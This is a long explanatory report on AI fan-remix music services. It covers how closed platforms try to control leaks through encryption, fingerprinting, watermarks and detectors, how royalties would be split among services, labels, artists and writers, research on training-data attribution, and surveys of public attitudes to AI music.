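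Systems of this kind encrypt the audio before sending it. The fan's player requests a key from a server, and the server checks that the account may play the track. A protected part of the device then uses the key to decrypt the audio. Someone who copies the encrypted file without the key cannot play it.

Encryption can prevent casual copying but not determined copying, because the device eventually has to produce ordinary sound, which people can record. Encryption may also help a company in court. Even under Udio's narrow reading of US law, it is illegal to bypass a measure that stops people from hearing a work, and nobody can hear an encrypted track without the key.

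The music industry has tried to control copying before, with poor results. In 2005, Sony BMG sold CDs that secretly installed copy-protection software on customers' computers. The software created security holes, and the company had to recall millions of discs. When an interviewer asked Sanchez why control would work this time, he admitted he didn't remember that era and described Udio's approach as "the best effort at control". He added that artists can already have recordings that imitate their voices taken down, and said a federal law on voice and likeness would make this easier.

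### Fingerprints

If a version does get out, somebody has to recognise it among the millions of songs that people upload. The oldest tool for this is fingerprinting, in which software reduces a recording to a compact description and looks for a match in a database.

Avery Wang of Shazam, the song-recognition company, published a well-known method for identifying songs from short clips in 2003. It finds the loudest points in a recording's spectrogram and links nearby points in pairs. For each pair, it stores the two frequencies and the time between them. A single pair could occur in many songs, but if dozens of pairs from a clip match a known track in order and spacing, the clip almost certainly comes from that track. In Wang's tests, the method identified half of the 15-second clips when the added noise had about eight times as much energy as the music.

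This makes fingerprinting good at finding copies of a particular recording and bad at finding new performances of the same song. A fan's dance version that keeps the singer's recorded voice might match her original. If the software generated every sound afresh, the version would contain none of the original recording to match, and the label would need a tool that compares melodies. Such tools exist, but they have to allow for changes of key and speed, and they can mistake similar songs for the same one.

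A closed service can get around this because it has every fan version before anyone can leak it. It could fingerprint each one and share the fingerprints with YouTube and Spotify, which could then look for copies. The database might become enormous. Soon after Udio launched in 2024, its users were making about 864,000 songs a day, or some 315 million a year, roughly three times the size of Spotify's whole catalogue at the time. ElevenLabs could keep the database smaller by fingerprinting only finished versions that fans choose to save.

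In October 2025, Universal Music Group listed fingerprinting among the changes to Udio's existing service. It did not say whether Udio would check uploads, finished songs or both.

### Watermarks

A service can watermark its own tracks instead of having to recognise them later. The software hides a short message in the finished audio by making small changes that listeners should not notice. A matching detector can read the message even if the song is not in any fingerprint database.

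The length of a watermark's message limits how much it can reveal about a track. AudioSeal, a watermark that Meta released in 2024, can carry 16 bits, or 65,536 possible messages. That is plenty for identifying the service and the model that made a track. Numbering each song would also let the service trace a leaked track to the account that made it, but at Udio's early rate of ten songs per second, 16-bit numbers would run out in less than two hours. 32-bit numbers would last more than 13 years, though longer messages are generally harder to hide and to recover.

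Changes to the audio can also damage watermarks. In 2025 Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarking schemes against 22 types of alteration, in 109 settings, and none survived them all. This is a serious weakness against someone determined to remove a watermark, but it matters less for the average fan, who would probably post the track as it is.

The labels and AI companies seem to want watermarks despite these limits. Suno began adding them in August, according to Tate's *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* (2026). In April, Music Business Worldwide reported on patents linked to Universal that combine watermarking with systems for artist approval and automatic payment. But outside platforms can read a watermark only if they have its detector, and a track from an unlicensed tool may have no watermark.

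### Software that detects AI audio

Classifiers score how likely a track is to be AI-generated, without any help from the company that made it. People are bad at judging this. In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 9,000 people listened to two AI songs and one human-made song, and 97% could not correctly pick out the AI songs.

Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer trained a classifier to tell real songs from copies that had passed through the kind of compression software music generators use, and it was right 99.8% of the time. But they warned that this score was misleading, because the classifier could fail on altered audio or audio from an unfamiliar generator. In a later paper, they explained that detection can be easy because the last stage of many generators leaves small, regularly spaced peaks in the sound's frequencies. These peaks depend on the generator's design, so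 changing the design may make existing detectors less reliable.

Fan versions pose two more problems for detectors. First, a track with a real singer over a generated backing is only partly AI, and a detector trained to separate wholly human songs from wholly generated ones may give it an ambiguous score. Second, even a perfect detector would show only that AI made the track, not whether it had leaked from a closed service. Artem Adyrkhaev, who runs the Moscow Music School, told Kommersant FM that, according to Deezer, half of the songs people upload there are now entirely AI-made. A leaked remix would be hidden among hundreds of thousands of these every week.

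Even with a detector built specifically for leaked versions, many flags would be wrong because leaks would be rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform receives 100,000 uploads, of which 1,000 are leaked fan versions. Its detector finds 95% of the leaks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other uploads. It correctly flags 950 tracks and misses 50. It also flags 495 of the 99,000 other uploads, so about a third of its 1,445 flags are wrong.

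The first row of the table shows this example. The other two change one number each.

| Leaked versions in 100,000 uploads | Innocent tracks wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 950 | 495 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 95 | about 500 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | about 50 | 5% |

A closed service that works well makes leaks rarer, so each flag is more likely to be wrong. A platform that automatically removed every flagged track would then mostly remove the work of innocent musicians. It would do better to check flagged tracks a second time, such as by looking for a watermark or asking a person to listen.

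A small error rate can still produce many errors, as YouTube's Content ID shows. The system fingerprints uploads and lets rights holders block them or earn money from them. In the first half of 2021, it made more than 700 million claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of these, but they won about 2.2 million disputes, or 60% of those they filed.

### What awaits a version that gets out

A leaked version will meet stricter rules on other platforms than it would have a year ago. YouTube's music executive Diab (2026) announced on 4 December 2026, in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, that the platform was excluding tracks made entirely by AI from subscription payouts. Kommersant FM reported the change two days later. YouTube is not banning AI music, and the uploader can still earn advertising money. Diab told the Financial Times that cheap AI tracks had been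 taking money from human artists, but that the financial effect so far was not significant (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*).

Rules elsewhere vary widely. The table draws on Flynn's *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (2026) and Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026).

| Platform | Labels | Payment | Recommendations |
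|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Songs in which AI played a significant part | Advertising only for fully AI tracks | Fewer for low-quality AI music |
| Spotify | Artist profiles that do not represent a real person, plus voluntary credits on songs | Normal royalties once a track passes 1,000 streams | None for AI personas, or for tracks it considers slop or spam |
| Deezer | Fully AI tracks | None for fraudulent streams | None for fully AI tracks |
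| Tidal | Not applicable from 9 December, when its ban begins | None | None |

YouTube Music started labelling songs on 15 October. A song gets a label if AI provided its basis or changed it substantially, for example by supplying the vocals, according to Kommersant's *YouTube Music ввел маркировку для ИИ-песен* (2026). Songs that used AI only a little may not be labelled. YouTube finds fully AI tracks by combining its own detection software with uploaders' disclosures and watermarks, Constantin reported.

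Spotify's "AI Persona" badge would do little about a leaked remix. Spotify describes it as "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made", according to NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). A real person who uploaded a leaked version under her own name would not get the badge, and the separate credits for AI use depend on her disclosing it honestly. But Houghton reported that Spotify does remove unauthorised voice clones.

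What happens to a version on YouTube depends on how the software made it. If a folk singer's recorded voice is still in the dance track, the version is not entirely AI-generated, so it may keep its share of subscription money. But Content ID has a good chance of finding it, and her label could block it or collect its advertising revenue. If the software generated everything, Content ID may miss the track, but YouTube can exclude it from subscription payouts once it recognises the track as AI-generated.

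YouTube's new voice tool could also help when a generated version appears there. Once an artist signs up, the tool scans the site for AI imitations of their singing, and they can ask YouTube to remove a match or leave it up. Unlike Content ID, it does not yet let artists earn money from a match, Flynn reported.

Labels alone give artists little protection, experts told Lubnina's station in October. Nikita Danilov, who heads Russia's National Federation of the Music Industry, said Russian services rely mainly on rights holders to declare AI tracks, while Deezer and YouTube look for them. He thought labels worked better when they also affected recommendations. The singer Alex Lim said he had turned on a setting in Yandex Music to reduce AI songs but still got some. His relatives send him AI tracks and ask whether he is the singer, so for him a label at least prevents confusion.

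These rules would do more to discourage someone who uploads hundreds of leaked versions for royalties than a fan who posts one for fun, because they take away part of the royalties, which the fan never expected to earn.

### Paying for a song you cannot keep

Fans object that they pay for a tool and spend time making a song, but cannot take it off the platform. Udio's users had the strongest case in 2025, because they had paid for a service that included downloads. ElevenLabs can at least tell customers the rules before they pay. Those customers could still lose their songs if they cancelled, if an artist withdrew or if the platform shut down.

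The labels reply that the fan's version depends on somebody else's song, and that releasing it outside the service would harm that song's artist. The fan may not own any copyright in the new version either. Streaming subscribers already accept losing access when they stop paying. But someone who leaves Spotify can hear the same songs on another service, while a fan's remix may exist nowhere else.

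Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, has a more practical objection to strict control. In August he said that users "don't really care about the lawsuits" and that people who cannot do what they want on Suno will go elsewhere, perhaps to an unlicensed open-source model that the labels cannot control. Warner reportedly has a stake in Suno, so he has a business reason to argue this, but anyone can already download alternatives such as the song generator ACE-Step. Because a closed service cannot take such tools away from fans, it has to offer them something better, such as original studio vocals or an audience of other fans.

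A service could also let a fan send friends a link that plays the song inside the app, or export a short watermarked clip. Either would probably be enough for someone who made a remix for a friend's birthday, but a DJ who needs the whole file for a set would have to use something else.

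## How the money is divided

Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs have promised that artists and songwriters will be "fairly compensated", but they have published no terms and have not said what would trigger a payment. A singer could earn money when ElevenLabs trains a model on her recordings, when a fan makes a version of her song, when someone plays that version, or in all three cases. Udio and Spotify have revealed slightly more about their plans, which differ.

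### Udio's two payments

Artists who join Udio's new platform will earn money when it trains a model on their songs, and again when subscribers use those songs to make something. The Decoder attributed this promise to Universal, while Radio X attributed it to an unnamed source close to the deal, who said songwriters would be paid too. Stuff (2025) pointed out that the settlement is private, so outsiders do not know how Universal will calculate the payments.

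The training payment is harder to divide, because no fan has chosen a song yet. If Udio paid $1 million to train a model on 100,000 recordings, and Universal divided the money equally by recording, a singer with 50 songs would account for $500. If Universal divided it by streams instead, a star with 1% of the plays would account for $10,000, and an obscure singer for perhaps a few cents. Neither rule measures how much each artist's recordings contributed to what the model learned. A rare recording of an unusual instrument may contribute more than another hit that sounds like the last one. It is also unclear whether Udio will pay once or every time it trains a new model.

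The output payment will apparently depend on how many versions fans make. If so, a flat subscription limits how much each version can earn. If a fan pays $10 a month and half of it goes to rights holders, each version earns them 5 cents when she makes 100 that month and $1 when she makes five. Paying by versions made suits a closed service like Udio, where the person who made a track may often be its only listener.

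### Spotify's plan to pay by plays

Spotify intends to base payments on plays instead. Its chief financial officer, Christian Luiga, said in November that remix streams would earn money from the same pool as any other song, Schwarzkopp reported. Spotify divides this pool, which is part of its revenue, among rights holders according to their share of all plays. Luiga said Spotify would also charge for the remix feature itself, in a way that preserved the margin "for us and for them", where "them" presumably meant the labels. He wanted a model that would last for many years and saw no need to rush.

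Royalties from fan remixes would go to the artists behind the original songs, according to a Financial Times report cited by Music Business Worldwide. Spotify is also building a way to include remixes in playlists and count their plays toward the original tracks on its charts, so remixes an artist has never heard could raise a song's chart position. Hypebot reported that each remix will also link to the original track and artist, which may lead some listeners to play the original.

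The reported plan does not mention payment to the fan. It also does not say whether another singer would be paid when a version imitates their voice. In the earlier example of Anna's ballad in Ben's voice, Anna would earn royalties as the original artist, but Ben might earn nothing, even if people listened because of his voice. Grimes, by contrast, took half of the recording royalties for the use of her voice alone.

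Spotify's 1,000-stream threshold for royalties could also leave most fan versions earning nothing. If 10,000 fans each made a version of the same song and the versions got 200,000 plays between them, the average version would have 20 plays. Spotify could avoid this by adding their plays to the original's total for royalties as well as for charts, but it has not said it will.

*Deezer launches a remix tool that does not use AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Deezer pays royalties on every stream of a remixed track.

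### Does a remix raise the artist's share?

Söderström told investors in September that a fan's remix of an artist's song "actually increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". Whether he is right depends on what people would have played instead of the remix.

The standard pro-rata formula is:

payment = pool × artist's plays / all plays

If a pool of $1,000,000 is shared across 100 million plays, an artist with 1 million of those plays earns $10,000. Now suppose that fans make remixes of her songs that get 200,000 plays.

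| What the remix plays replace | Artist's plays | All plays | Her music earns | Everyone else's earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remixes yet | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| Nothing (extra listening) | 1,200,000 | 100,200,000 | $11,976 | $988,024 |
| Other artists' songs | 1,200,000 | 100,000,000 | $12,000 | $988,000 |
| Her own original songs | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | $10,000 | $990,000 |

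Söderström's claim holds in the second and third rows but fails in the last, where fans only swap one version of her song for another. In practice, some remix plays will probably be extra listening and others will replace her originals. If the split were even, her music would earn $10,989.

The last two columns always add up to $1,000,000, so every dollar she gains comes from other artists, even when fans listen more. If remixes increased every artist's plays by 20%, nobody's share would change, and she would earn $10,000 again. If everyone else's plays rose by 20% and she alone refused to take part, her music would earn $8,347.

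The sums are much larger on the real service. Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025 (Spotify, 2026). If remixes shifted 0.1% of that, about $11 million would move from some rights holders to others.

An add-on fee can change this by bringing in new money. Suppose 10,000 subscribers pay $5 each for the remix tool, and Spotify adds 70% of the fees to the pool, which grows to $1,035,000. In the extra-listening case, the artist's music then earns $12,395, and all other music earns $1,022,605, which is also more than before. Everyone else would break even once the add-on contributed $2,000 to the pool, which would take 572 buyers at these rates.

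That result depends on Spotify putting the fees into the general pool. It could instead share them only among participating artists, as a reward for joining. Artists who refused would then lose a little from the general pool and get nothing from the new fees. Spotify may also want to cover the cost of running the AI before it shares anything.

Söderström has argued that artists should offer AI versions of their songs on Spotify because the fans and the royalty pool are already there, according to Music Business Worldwide. ElevenLabs has to build a pool from nothing, so it will have less to share at first. But if its money comes from fans who pay specifically to use the platform, an artist who stays away loses no ordinary streaming income unless those fans spend less on streaming as a result.

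### From the subscriber to the singer

The artist's music earns the $10,000 in the example, but companies take most of it before she is paid. The next table shows how one dollar is divided, using assumed round figures that resemble ordinary streaming deals. The service keeps 30 cents, the label gets 55 and the publisher gets 15. The label then pays 20% of its share to the performer, and the publisher pays 75% of its share to the writers.

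| Who ends up with it | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|
| Service | 30 |
| Label | 44 |
| Performer | 11 |
| Publisher | 3.75 |
| Writers | 11.25 |

An artist who sings and writes alone gets just over 22 cents. A singer who performs other people's songs gets 11 cents. If five writers share a song equally, each gets 2.25 cents. A singer who owns her recordings and releases them herself could keep most of the label's 55 cents, less her distributor's fee.

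An AI service may keep more than 30 cents, because generating audio costs more than streaming a finished file. If it kept half of each dollar and the other proportions stayed the same, the performer's share would fall to about 8 cents.

At these rates, the person who sang the song might receive little of a remix's income. In the extra-listening example, the remixes added $1,976, of which the label would receive $1,553 and the publisher $423. From those amounts, the performer would get $311 and the writers $318.

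The performer may not receive the $311 if she has an unrecouped advance. An advance is money that a label pays an artist up front and recovers from her royalties. The label usually recovers recording costs the same way. If she owes $50,000, the label credits the $311 to her balance and pays her nothing, but still keeps its own 44 cents of each dollar. Clearing the balance from remixes alone would take 161 payments of that size, although her other royalties would also reduce it. Writers can also owe their publishers for advances, but they often receive part of their performance royalties directly from a collecting society.

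The major labels have relaxed this rule for some veteran artists. In 2021 Sony said it would start paying royalties to certain artists who had signed before 2000, even if they had never recouped. Warner and Universal announced similar programmes in early 2022. Söderström is pitching to artists from the 1980s and 1990s, so these programmes could determine whether some of them receive any money from fan remixes.

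The 20% rate is also open to dispute. Many recording contracts set one royalty for records the label sells and a much higher one, often half, for recordings it licenses to another company. Eminem's early producers, F.B.T. Productions, had a contract that paid 12% to 20% on sales and 50% on licences. In 2010 a US appeals court ruled that the higher rate applied to downloads sold through Apple's iTunes store, because Universal's label Aftermath had licensed the recordings to Apple. An artist with a similar contract could argue that AI training or fan remixes count as licensed uses too. At 50%, the performer's share of each dollar would rise from 11 cents to 27.5 cents. Newer contracts often cover streaming explicitly, but a contract from 1985 would not mention AI.

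### Splitting a mashup

A mashup also needs a rule for dividing money between songs. Suppose a fan combines 90 seconds of Anna's ballad with 30 seconds of Dev's song, and the result earns $100 after the service takes its cut. The service could give each song half, or divide the money by duration. The table also splits each song's money between recording and composition, in the same 55-to-15 ratio as before.

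| Who receives it | Equal split | Split by duration |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's label | $39.29 | $58.93 |
| Publishers of Anna's ballad | $10.71 | $16.07 |
| Dev's label | $39.29 | $19.64 |
| Publishers of Dev's song | $10.71 | $5.36 |
| **Total for Anna's ballad** | **$50** | **$75** |
| **Total for Dev's song** | **$50** | **$25** |

An equal split is easy to understand, but it would give Dev's song half the money even if the fan used only two seconds of it. Dividing by duration avoids that, but it values every second equally, even though Dev's 30 seconds might be the chorus that made people press play.

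Duration is also hard to define when the songs overlap, as they do in most mashups. If Anna's piano plays for the full two minutes and Dev sings over it for 30 seconds, the service would count 120 seconds of her song and 30 of his, so Anna's side would get $80 and Dev's $20. The service would also have to decide how to treat the drums its software added.

In ordinary sampling, the parties negotiate each case, and the result depends heavily on who has more bargaining power. The Verve gave up their songwriting royalties for "Bitter Sweet Symphony" over a sample from an orchestral version of a Rolling Stones song, and got them back only in 2019, after Mick Jagger and Keith Richards agreed. A fan platform could not negotiate every mashup separately, so it would need a rule that every artist accepts in advance. An equal split may be easier to agree on, because an artist cannot know beforehand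 whether fans will use more or less of her song than of the other.

### Paying for music that has no single source

A fan's choice of song from a menu identifies whose song it is, but not whose music influenced a newly generated backing track. To pay those musicians according to their contributions, a service needs attribution, an estimate of how much each existing song contributed to an AI output.

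The most direct test would be to retrain the model without one song and see whether it could still produce the same output. Doing this for every song in a large catalogue would cost far more than the royalties were worth, so researchers look for cheaper methods.

**Similarity measures** compare the finished track with the training songs. Software turns each piece of audio into a list of numbers and looks for the training songs whose lists are closest to the track's. This method doesn't require access to the inside of the model, so an outside auditor could use it. But a similar song may have had no influence on the track, since thousands of house tracks share the same beat.

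In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested this approach on outputs whose sources they knew. They adapted copies of three existing music generators to particular melodies, instruments, musicians and genres, using one to six clips for each copy. This produced 648 models and 95,456 samples. They then checked whether four programs of this kind could match each sample to the right clips. Among other improvements, they tried training an extra layer for the matching. They concluded that attribution "remains challenging" and that results varied substantially between settings. The test was also simpler than a royalty system would be, because each model had learned its new material from a handful of clips and the researchers knew which ones.

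**Influence estimates** look inside the model. Training on a song changes the model's internal numbers in a certain direction, which mathematicians call a gradient. The software calculates that direction for each training song, and then the direction that would make the model more likely to produce the fan's track. In the simplest method, the score is the product of the two:

score = gₛ · gₜ

Here gₛ is the gradient for the training song and gₜ is the gradient for the fan's track. A high score means that training on the song made the model more likely to generate that track.

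These scores are still poor predictors of what happens when researchers retrain a model. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, compared four methods on a model that generates piano music, for which retraining results were available. The methods' correlations with those results ranged from 0.09 to 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. On a larger model that generates audio, some methods picked almost the same training tracks for every output.

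That would have odd effects on royalties. If one drum track scores highly for everything, the drummer earns money when a fan generates a harp solo. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, measured how common this is, using four music models and 30,000 ten-second training clips. They split each clip's score into three parts:

score = general influence + influence on a group of outputs + influence on one output

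The general part accounted for between 1.4% and 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and the method. These percentages show that the choice of method could greatly change who gets paid, although they are not shares of the money.

The general part does seem to reflect some real influence, however. When the researchers removed the 3,000 clips with the highest general scores and retrained the models, the new models were less likely to produce the original outputs than models trained without 3,000 random clips. The drummer may therefore have helped the model make music of every kind. A service with two payments, like Udio's, could reward that general influence through the training payment and influence on a particular track through the output payment. No company has announced such a system.

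With **unlearning**, the software makes a copy of the model forget the fan's track, then checks which training songs the copy has become worse at reproducing. Those songs presumably contributed to the track. Researchers had applied an earlier form of this method to music generators by 2025.

Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, improved the method at Sony AI. While the copy forgets the output, their software keeps training it on the original data so that it does not forget everything else. For each training item, they compare the model's error before forgetting, L₁, with the error afterwards, L₂:

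score = (L₂ − L₁) / (L₂ + L₁)

Dividing by the sum matters because some items are harder to reproduce than others. An increase in error from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a score of 0.20, while the same increase from 0.50 to 0.55 gives only 0.05. The researchers average this score over 100 comparisons, using the same random noise for both models so that chance differences do not obscure the result.

Their method clearly outperformed earlier ones on three datasets, but these contained small images, not music. It also has to adjust a new copy of the model for every output. At Udio's early rate of ten songs per second, applying the method to every track would be very expensive. A service could instead analyse a random sample of outputs and divide the money according to the averages, though artists who influence only a few unusual tracks might not be paid.

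A different solution is to **log the inputs** while the software makes the track. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) present MixAudio, a generator they built that takes audio and no text. The user supplies a recording to guide each new instrumental part, and can add existing parts of a song as musical context. MixAudio logs which recordings it used for each part.

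A record shows only that the software received a recording, so the researchers also tested whether the recordings affected the new part. When they replaced the guide, the part's similarity in timbre to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and its similarity to the original guide fell from 0.92 to 0.64. Replacing the context changed the harmony but barely changed the timbre. The researchers propose crediting the owner of the guide recording for the sound, and the owners of the composition in the context for the harmony and tempo, which would give a service a basis for paying labels and publishers separately.

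This approach suits a fan platform because the fan has to choose a song anyway. But MixAudio does not generate vocals, and its records don't cover the songs it was trained on. The researchers searched its training data for songs that it had reproduced without being given them as inputs, and found few. Most of the researchers work for Neutune, the company behind MixAudio, so an independent test would be useful.

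### Whether attribution is good enough to pay people

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, asked how accurate attribution must be before it makes sense to base royalties on it. They trained an audio model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. From this they estimated each artist's real contribution to 200 generated tracks and compared those estimates with the scores from two attribution methods.

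At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee. The two methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. A service could rescale the scores to fit its budget, but that would not help with several artists whose scores were positive under one method and negative under the other. In a second experiment, with written melodies and harmonies from 100 artists, no artist had scores precise enough for a royalty to work better.

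The researchers' formula for the royalty rate shows why precision matters so much. In its simplest form, it is:

royalty rate = (1 / α) × S / (1 + S)

S measures the real variation in an artist's contribution relative to the random error in measuring it, and α measures how strongly she dislikes unpredictable income. For a typical artist in the study, S was about 0.05. If α is 2, her royalty should be only about 2.4% of the revenue credited to her, and the rest of her pay should be a fixed fee. If S rose to 1, the royalty would rise to 25%. The researchers estimate that closing half the gap between current and perfect attribution would take measurements 25 to 40 times more precise.

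The formula assumes that somebody wants pay to reflect contribution. In the same model, a service that cares only about its profit offers a fixed fee even when attribution is good, because artists demand extra money to accept an uncertain income. Artists may therefore need to insist on royalties in their contracts, or a regulator may have to require them.

For now, the most defensible way for a fan platform to divide the money is probably to pay royalties on the AI versions to the owners of the songs fans choose, and a fixed fee to everyone whose music trained the model. This would overpay some people and underpay others, but artists could at least check the calculation.

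### The dispute over secret terms

Artists need to see how their share is calculated in order to check it. After Universal settled with Udio, Ron Gubitz, who runs the Music Artists Coalition, said that "participation without fair compensation isn't partnership; it's just permission" (Complete Music Update, 2025).

The companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, mainly about the total price. If ElevenLabs published what it pays Universal, Sony could use the figure as a starting point in its own negotiations, and Universal's other partners could demand the same price. Universal could still tell artists what percentage of the licence money they will receive, and whether it will deduct unpaid advances, without revealing the total.

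Secrecy also makes it harder to judge an attribution system. Zhang and colleagues argue that if artists overestimate how precisely a service measures their contribution, the service can profit from work they do in the hope of royalties. Artists who underestimate that precision may leave even though they would be better off staying. The researchers recommend that services disclose how accurate their measurements are and let an independent body, such as a collecting society, oversee them.

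The EU's 2019 copyright directive generally entitles authors and performers to information, at least once a year, about how companies have used their work, what revenue it generated and what they are owed. American artists usually depend on their contracts, which may let them audit the label's accounts but not read its agreements with other companies.

Universal's promises about sharing the money are broad. In its Udio announcement, it said the new licences would provide "further revenue opportunities" for artists and songwriters, in addition to the "compensatory legal settlement", Music Business Worldwide reported. This statement offers artists a chance to earn from the licences, but does not commit Universal to sharing the compensation Udio paid for past use. In June 2026 musicians sued Warner and Universal over AI settlement money, Tech Times reported.

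The labels made more specific promises in earlier disputes. In 2015 a leaked contract showed that Spotify had agreed to pay Sony up to $42.5 million in advances over three years. Artists wanted to know what happened to any part of such advances that exceeded the streaming royalties earned, and all three major labels said they shared it with artists. A licence with an AI company could raise the same question if it includes a large advance.

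The labels also owned shares in Spotify, which became very valuable when the company went public in 2018. All three promised to share the proceeds of any sale with artists, but on different terms. Sony paid artists even if they hadn't earned back their advances, whereas Warner put the money towards what they owed. When Taylor Swift signed with Universal that year, she made it a condition that the label pay its artists their share of any sale in cash, whatever they owed. Universal could make the same commitment for AI settlements and for the ElevenLabs licence.

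## Whether fans want this and what it does to the original songs

A remix service needs people who want to make new versions of songs, or at least hear them. Artists are also concerned about whether these versions will bring their original recordings more plays or fewer. Most of the evidence on demand is indirect, because pollsters have usually asked about music that AI generates from scratch and seldom about new versions of songs people already know.

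### Who wants to make versions

In November 2025 the AI music generator Suno said that nearly 100 million people had used it. Billboard, citing an investor presentation, reported that users were generating 7 million songs a day. By February 2026 Suno had 2 million paying subscribers, equal to about 2% of the November user total.

Only a small minority of Generation Z (people born from about 1997 to 2012) have created their own songs with AI, according to YPulse's *Gen Z's Real Relationship with AI Music* (2026), although the firm thinks the number could grow. For its music research in May 2026, YPulse surveyed 1,500 people aged 13 to 39 in the United States and Canada and 2,500 in five European countries. MIDiA Research, the consultancy where Tatiana Cirisano works, also describes AI music platforms as niche among consumers and asks whether they are too easy to use. Someone who gets a finished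 song by typing one sentence may not feel that they made it.

Russians spent 45% more time in AI music services than a year earlier, and traffic to the services rose more than 20%, according to Vedomosti's *Россияне стали тратить на 45% больше времени в музыкальных нейросетях* (2026). The figures come from subscribers of one mobile operator, Yota, and don't show how many people use these services or whether they use them to make songs or to listen.

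The best evidence that people want altered versions of familiar songs comes from TikTok, where sped-up and slowed-down hits have been popular for years. Pex, a company that identifies music in online videos, estimated that 38% of the songs on TikTok in 2023 were altered in speed, pitch or some other way, up from 25% a year earlier. But this is mainly evidence that people like to use altered versions, not that they want to make them, because one person can speed up a song and thousands of others can then put it in their videos. TikTok users also pay nothing for these versions, whereas Spotify may charge $4 to $5 a month.

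The remix tool could be a respectable business even if few subscribers paid for it. If 1% of Spotify's 293 million subscribers paid $5 a month, the fees would come to about $176 million a year, which is small compared with the $11 billion that Spotify paid the music industry in 2025. To match those fees at the same price, ElevenLabs would need nearly 3 million paying customers of its own.

### Who wants to hear them

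In her November column on the ElevenLabs platform, Lubnina reported that 40% of Generation Z respondents in the United States and Britain thought AI music had no place on streaming services. She credited the figure to "Milton Partners". In a column three days earlier, she had described a survey of attitudes to AI by "Miltown Partners", which questioned nearly 6,500 people and held focus groups by age. Both names probably refer to Milltown Partners, a London communications consultancy, and the 40% probably comes from the same survey, although the earlier column does not mention music. Neither column gives the wording of the question or the number of young people who answered it.

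The figure is in line with other polls. *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026), by the music data company Luminate, found more Americans put off by AI music than attracted to it. Angus Reid Forum USA, a polling organisation, and MAX, a marketing firm that pairs brands with musicians, found many sceptics in Generation Z. The marketing bureau (Uni)verse surveyed residents of Russia's largest cities, as reported in Piter.tv's *Более 75% слушателей захотели знать о маркировке ИИ музыки*. The largest international survey, carried out by Ipsos for Deezer, was presented on 17 November in Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026).

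| Survey | Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminate | September 2025 | US consumers | 44% are less interested in music made with generative AI, and 24% are more interested |
| Angus Reid Forum USA | Undated | 1,007 US adults | 55% prefer artists not to use AI in their creative work (71% of Generation Z) |
| MAX | March 2026 | 14,000 US consumers aged 13 to 64 | 35% of Generation Z would stop liking a song after learning that AI created it |
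| (Uni)verse | July 2026 | Residents of large Russian cities | 43% see no problem with AI music if it sounds good |
| Deezer and Ipsos | Published November 2026 | 6,672 streaming users in eight countries | 61% would listen to fully AI music at least once, out of curiosity |

The results depend heavily on the wording, and one person could honestly agree with all five statements. Deezer's 61% is the most favourable figure in the table, but people who would listen once out of curiosity may not want to listen again, and 41% of the same streaming users would like to filter fully AI music out of their service. The Russian question is also conditional on the music being good.

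Americans' opinion of AI music has been getting worse. Luminate's measure of net interest, the share of people who are more interested in AI music minus the share who are less interested, fell from −13 points in May 2025 to −20 that autumn, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). About a third of respondents were indifferent, LAist reported. In the Deezer survey, the share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians dropped from 54% to 37% in a year.

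Polls differ on which generation is most open to AI music. In a November 2025 poll of Americans reported by Malay Mail (2025), Generation Z was the most receptive to music created entirely by AI. Luminate instead found that Millennials, now aged about 30 to 45, were the most open. In its figures, published by RouteNote, 13% of Millennials felt very comfortable with AI-generated music, compared with 9% of Generation Z, 10% of Generation X and 8% of Baby Boomers. These gaps are small, but they give ElevenLabs little reason to assume that teenagers will be its keenest customers, and people in their mid-thirties also have more money and more old favourites to remix.

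In *Udio 2.0 Could Face Consumers Reluctant to Embrace AI Music*, Luminate reported that 45% of Americans were uncomfortable with using AI to create original music and only 24% were comfortable. But Udio's new platform will also let people rework existing songs with the artists' agreement. People who dislike AI because it threatens musicians might accept it when the musician has agreed and is paid. This group could be large, since 69% of people in the Deezer survey thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods.

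The survey that Lubnina described in her earlier column gives some support to this idea. Young people accepted special effects made with AI but not AI actors or influencers, and a promise that people would still make the decisions did the most to improve their attitude to the technology. A dance remix of a real singer's song, made with her permission, is more like the special effects, while a song in which software imitates her voice may seem closer to the AI actor.

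Malay Mail reported on the poll that came closest to asking about such voices. About a third of Americans were open to music from AI avatars of pop, rap, country or rock artists. It is unclear whether they imagined a version of a star they loved or an invented performer.

Angelo described the licensing deals as partly a bet that fans will find the technology less mysterious once they have played with it. In the survey of generations and AI, about a third of young people sometimes felt guilty about using AI, and occasional users felt this more strongly than daily ones. Perhaps people get used to AI, but it is just as possible that those who feel guilty avoid using it.

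### How much AI music people upload and play

AI tracks make up a huge share of new uploads but a tiny share of listening, so opinion polls matter more than they would if people already listened to them a lot.

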